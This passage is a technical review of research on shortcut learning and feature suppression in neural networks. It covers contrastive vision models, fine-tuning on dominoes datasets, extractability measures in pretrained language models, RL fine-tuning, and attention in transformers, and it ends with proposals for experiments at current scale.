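CLIP's training is also contrastive, but the two views are an image and its caption. In *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?*, Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024) adapted Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset to study what such training leaves out. They paired images that had the same shape but independently varying textures and colors. They then trained two AlexNets, one for each side of the pair, on 10,000 pairs with a loss like CLIP's. Afterward, a linear decoder could identify the shape perfectly, but the information about texture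 was gone.

Texture could not help the networks match the pairs, so this loss of texture is not feature suppression. Hermann and Lampinen had already found that uninformative cues become less decodable. The result still matters for CLIP, because a visual property that captions never mention also cannot help the model match images to captions.

In a second experiment, the texture of the first image determined the color of the second throughout training, so this link could help with matching. The decoder then had to judge whether new pairs followed the rule. With CLIP-style training, it did no better than chance. The decoder's design may explain this result, which otherwise looks more like suppression. A linear decoder that adds up separate evidence from two images cannot check whether a texture and a color belong together, however well the networks represent both. Dufumier and colleagues'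 own method, which combines the images in a nonlinear layer, scored 71.9%, but its score fell to exactly 50% when they made that layer linear.

One of Dufumier and colleagues' control experiments is closer to the dominoes. Their method also matches differently altered views of the same pair, so texture is useful for the matching. When they stopped cropping the first image of each pair, the decoder's accuracy on that image's texture fell from 84.4% to 25.7% (chance is 10%). Without cropping, the shape's exact position may have become an easy way to match the views, but they did not test which cue took over.

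Researchers still use this version of Trifeature, for example in *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026). Yarici and AlRegib argue that networks learn too little about relations between inputs, even when the loss in theory rewards learning them, because this takes extra computation. They add a separate loss for the part of the combined representation that a linear function of the individual inputs cannot predict. This raised the score on the texture-and-color rule by 5.98% over their baseline.

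### Dominoes and a pretrained encoder

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, trained a pretrained network on ten-class dominoes. They used a ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) that had learned from ImageNet photographs by a contrastive method, and compared four ways of training it:

- a new last layer only, with all other layers frozen
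- fine-tuning of the whole network
- a new last layer first, followed by fine-tuning of the whole network
- training of the whole network from random weights

The test used similar photographs from another collection, STL10, in place of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each cell gives accuracy with random digits, then accuracy with digits that match the photograph as in training.

| Training | 95% correlation | 99% correlation | 100% correlation |
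|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 79.1%, 91.6% | 78.6%, 93.9% | 77.0%, 95.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2%, 98.1% | 36.3%, 99.3% | 27.0%, 97.9% |
| Last layer, then fine-tuning | 84.2%, 97.9% | 78.1%, 94.8% | 75.5%, 95.9% |
| From random weights | 18.2%, 91.2% | 12.0%, 96.0% | 10.6%, 94.4% |

The network trained from random weights again relies on the digit. After training on perfectly correlated digits and photographs, it scores close to the 10% expected from guessing when tested with random digits. The same architecture with pretrained weights and a new last layer gets 77% right, although nothing in its training data favored the photograph over the digit.

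That 77% is close to the best this network could do with a new last layer. When Trivedi and colleagues trained such a layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the network correctly classified about 82% of photographs from outside the collection. Fine-tuning the whole network on CIFAR-10 gave 85% to 90%, depending on the test photographs, but fine-tuning it on perfectly correlated dominoes gave 27%. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from changing the pretrained layers while the digit was available.

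The digit may not have been the easy cue for this network, although Trivedi and colleagues call it the simple feature. The encoder had learned from photographs and had probably seen few handwritten digits, so the photograph may have been easier for a linear layer to use. They could have checked by training a last layer on each half of the dominoes alone and comparing how fast it learned. If the photograph was the easier cue, the top row of the table is only weak evidence about resistance to suppression. The second row would then be more surprising, because fine-tuning made the network follow the digit anyway.

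Their explanation resembles gradient starvation. If the new last layer already fits the data by using the digit, later fine-tuning sends little gradient toward features of the photograph. If so, making the first stage harder should help, for instance by perturbing the activations while the last layer learns. Three versions of this idea raised accuracy with random digits by at least 2 percentage points over the ordinary two-stage method. This fits the explanation, but a different last layer could also help in other ways. They did not try to decode the photograph after fine-tuning, so the network that scored 27% may have kept much of the information without using it.

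The same paper contains a possible natural example. Trivedi and colleagues took the ResNet-50 image encoder of a CLIP model, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and trained it to classify sketches. When they trained only a new last layer, the model scored 80% on clip art, paintings and photographs of the same objects. After fine-tuning, it scored 45%. They suspect that fine-tuning made it rely on shortcuts in the sketches, but they can't confirm which ones because nobody planted a cue in these images.

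### How easily a language model can extract a cue

BERT, a language model from 2018, also ignored a reliable cue that it represented. After fine-tuning, it accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, such overlap indicated the right answer 90% of the time. Who did what to whom was a more reliable cue, and a decoder could read it from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

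Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that which cue a model uses depends on how extractable each cue is after pretraining and on how much evidence there is against the spurious one. They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted correctly and confidently takes almost none.

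For example, suppose there are 2,000 sentences. A classifier that guesses on the first 100 and is then 99% confident in the right answer needs about 100 + 1,900 × 0.0145 ≈ 128 bits. If it starts to succeed only after 1,000 sentences, it needs about 1,015 bits. A low MDL therefore means the model learns the cue quickly. Lovering and colleagues let the whole model change during this measurement, so MDL measures almost directly how easy a cue is for that model. It also reflects the model's starting point, because pretraining can lower the MDL of one cue more than another's.

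They fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The core feature was a rule of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious feature was more superficial, such as the sentence's length or a particular opening word. At first, half of the 2,000 training sentences had both features and half had neither. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of them with ungrammatical sentences that had only the spurious feature. When 5% were replaced, the two features were as predictive as the cues in noisy LMS-7.

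For each of 20 pairs of features, they recorded the smallest share of conflicting sentences at which the model performed almost perfectly. They compared this with the MDL of the spurious feature divided by that of the core feature, which is high when the core feature is relatively easy. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the core feature was relative to the spurious one, the smaller the share of conflicting sentences the models needed. When the core feature was the easier of the two, the models tended to use it even if both features always occurred together in training.

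This is good evidence that relative ease, measured from the pretrained starting point, predicts which cue a model will use. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that relative ease causes the choice. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes one cue easier to extract, then checking whether its choice changes. None of the test sentences had the core feature alone, so a model that called a sentence grammatical only if both features were present would have passed.

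### More pretraining and a change of preference

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on datasets of 1 million to 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base model (about 125 million parameters), which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn a linguistic cue and a surface cue separately. They then fine-tuned each model on sentences in which both cues gave the right answer. In one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" exactly when "the" came before "a". On test sentences where the cues disagreed, the model's answers showed which one it was using.

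Models with little pretraining could learn the linguistic cues but strongly preferred the surface ones. Only the public model followed the linguistic cue with some regularity when both cues fit the training data. The others needed some examples in which the cues conflicted, and generally needed fewer of them the more pretraining they had received. Pretraining can therefore reverse a model's preference long after the model can learn both cues. The amount of text may not fully explain the difference between the models, because the public model's text was also more varied and some of the others were smaller.

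A possible explanation, suggested by Lovering and colleagues' measure, is that more pretraining makes linguistic cues quicker to learn, until models learn them faster than surface cues. Measuring the minimum description length of both cues at each amount of pretraining would test this.

### Reinforcement learning and prompts

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response and receives a score instead of a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test in this setting with GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters). The results were similar with GPT-2 Large (about 774 million).

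The model had to continue movie reviews. It scored high for writing positive text if the prompt contained the core feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The core feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. When the core and spurious features always occurred together in training, the model did better on conflicting prompts in tasks where the core feature was relatively easy to extract. In three tasks with increasingly difficult core features, conflicting prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model did well on prompts with only the spurious feature.

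The model could have reached the last of these figures without learning the core feature. With 50% conflicting prompts, only a quarter of the training prompts call for positive text, and the model's score on those prompts dropped sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text every time, which gives a high score on the conflicting prompts. They also left out runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs in which training had more or less succeeded.

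A language model can also choose between cues without further training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) examines prompts containing a few labeled examples that fit more than one rule. As Cruz and colleagues describe the results, GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, favored sentiment over topic. The model's weights do not change while it processes a prompt, so gradient starvation cannot occur then, though it could have shaped the preference during pretraining. Extractability is also hard to apply, because measuring it usually involves training.

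### Gradient starvation in transformers

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) claim that gradient starvation delays transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in learning long-range relations. An example is the link between a variable in a program and the line that defines it. On their account, the model first learns frequent local patterns such as punctuation, which reduces the gradient for the harder relations.

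Zhao and Du's most direct evidence comes from transformers with three or four layers, trained on very short artificial programs. A program might set a variable to 5, and the model would later have to give its value. Early in training, the gradients for the variable names stayed small even though the model still made large errors. Later, these gradients rose suddenly. When they blocked the gradients for the punctuation and keywords, or removed these symbols from the programs, the model learned the relation between a variable and its value sooner.

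These experiments do not control two cues as dominoes do. Punctuation and definitions are not alternative ways to get the same answer, because a semicolon does not indicate the value of a variable. A model that predicts punctuation perfectly still has the same error on the variable's value, so something other than gradient starvation in the usual sense must make the gradient small.

Part of their theory explains slow learning without invoking suppression. They approximate the loss as a quadratic function that is steep in the directions for syntax and shallow in those for long-range relations. As in the kernel explanation, the error in each direction shrinks at its own rate, regardless of the others. Removing the steep directions would therefore not speed up learning in the shallow ones, unless it allowed a larger step size.

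The other part of the theory does involve interference. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others, and they add up to 1. If nearly all the attention goes to a punctuation mark, little remains for the variable's definition. The gradient on the definition's attention score is proportional to that small weight, which falls exponentially with the gap between the two scores. A gap of 5 leaves a weight of about 0.7%. Such a small gradient could delay learning even while the model makes large errors, and this fits what they observed in the small transformers. But their interventions all used the same random seed, and removing the punctuation also makes the programs shorter and simpler.

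Zhao and Du also examined training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models. In the 160-million-parameter model, they tracked how well an attention head aligned with the ideal link from a variable to its definition. The alignment started near zero, rose briefly, fell, and then climbed steadily from about step 20,000. This evidence is hard to interpret because they write in the main text that they measured the alignment of the gradients, but the formula in their appendix is for the alignment of the weights. If they measured the weights, the low early values show only that the model had not yet learned the relation.

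The largest models tested were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. They were fine-tuned to fill in missing variable names, with an added loss that directs attention toward the right definition. On Python code, Llama's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 34.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 36.2% with the added loss. Qwen's rose from 89.0% to 89.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 90.9% with the added loss. The added loss gives the model the location of each definition, which ordinary fine-tuning does not, so it could help even if the model had no shortage of gradient. The experiments therefore do not test feature suppression, although the models are of a realistic size.

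### What a test at current scale would need

The experiments that controlled both cues during training used far smaller models than those widely used in 2026. They show that suppression can occur during contrastive pretraining and during fine-tuning, but they don't measure how strong it is in current language or vision-language models.

For fine-tuning, the gap would be easy to close. Lovering and colleagues' test needs only a few thousand generated sentences, and anyone with suitable hardware could run it on a current model with public weights. They would need to measure extractability again for that model and should add sentences that have the core feature alone.

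Testing pretraining takes more compute because researchers have to train at least two models. Zhao and Du's artificial programs would be a good place to start. Researchers could put a symbol just before the final question that indicates the right value in, say, 95% of the programs, while the variable's definition is always right. One model would train on these programs, and a second on programs in which the symbol is random. If the first model learned to use definitions later than the second, the symbol would have suppressed them. Recording each example's pull and the attention weights during training would help show whether low error or misplaced attention had caused the delay. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show how the delay changes with model size.
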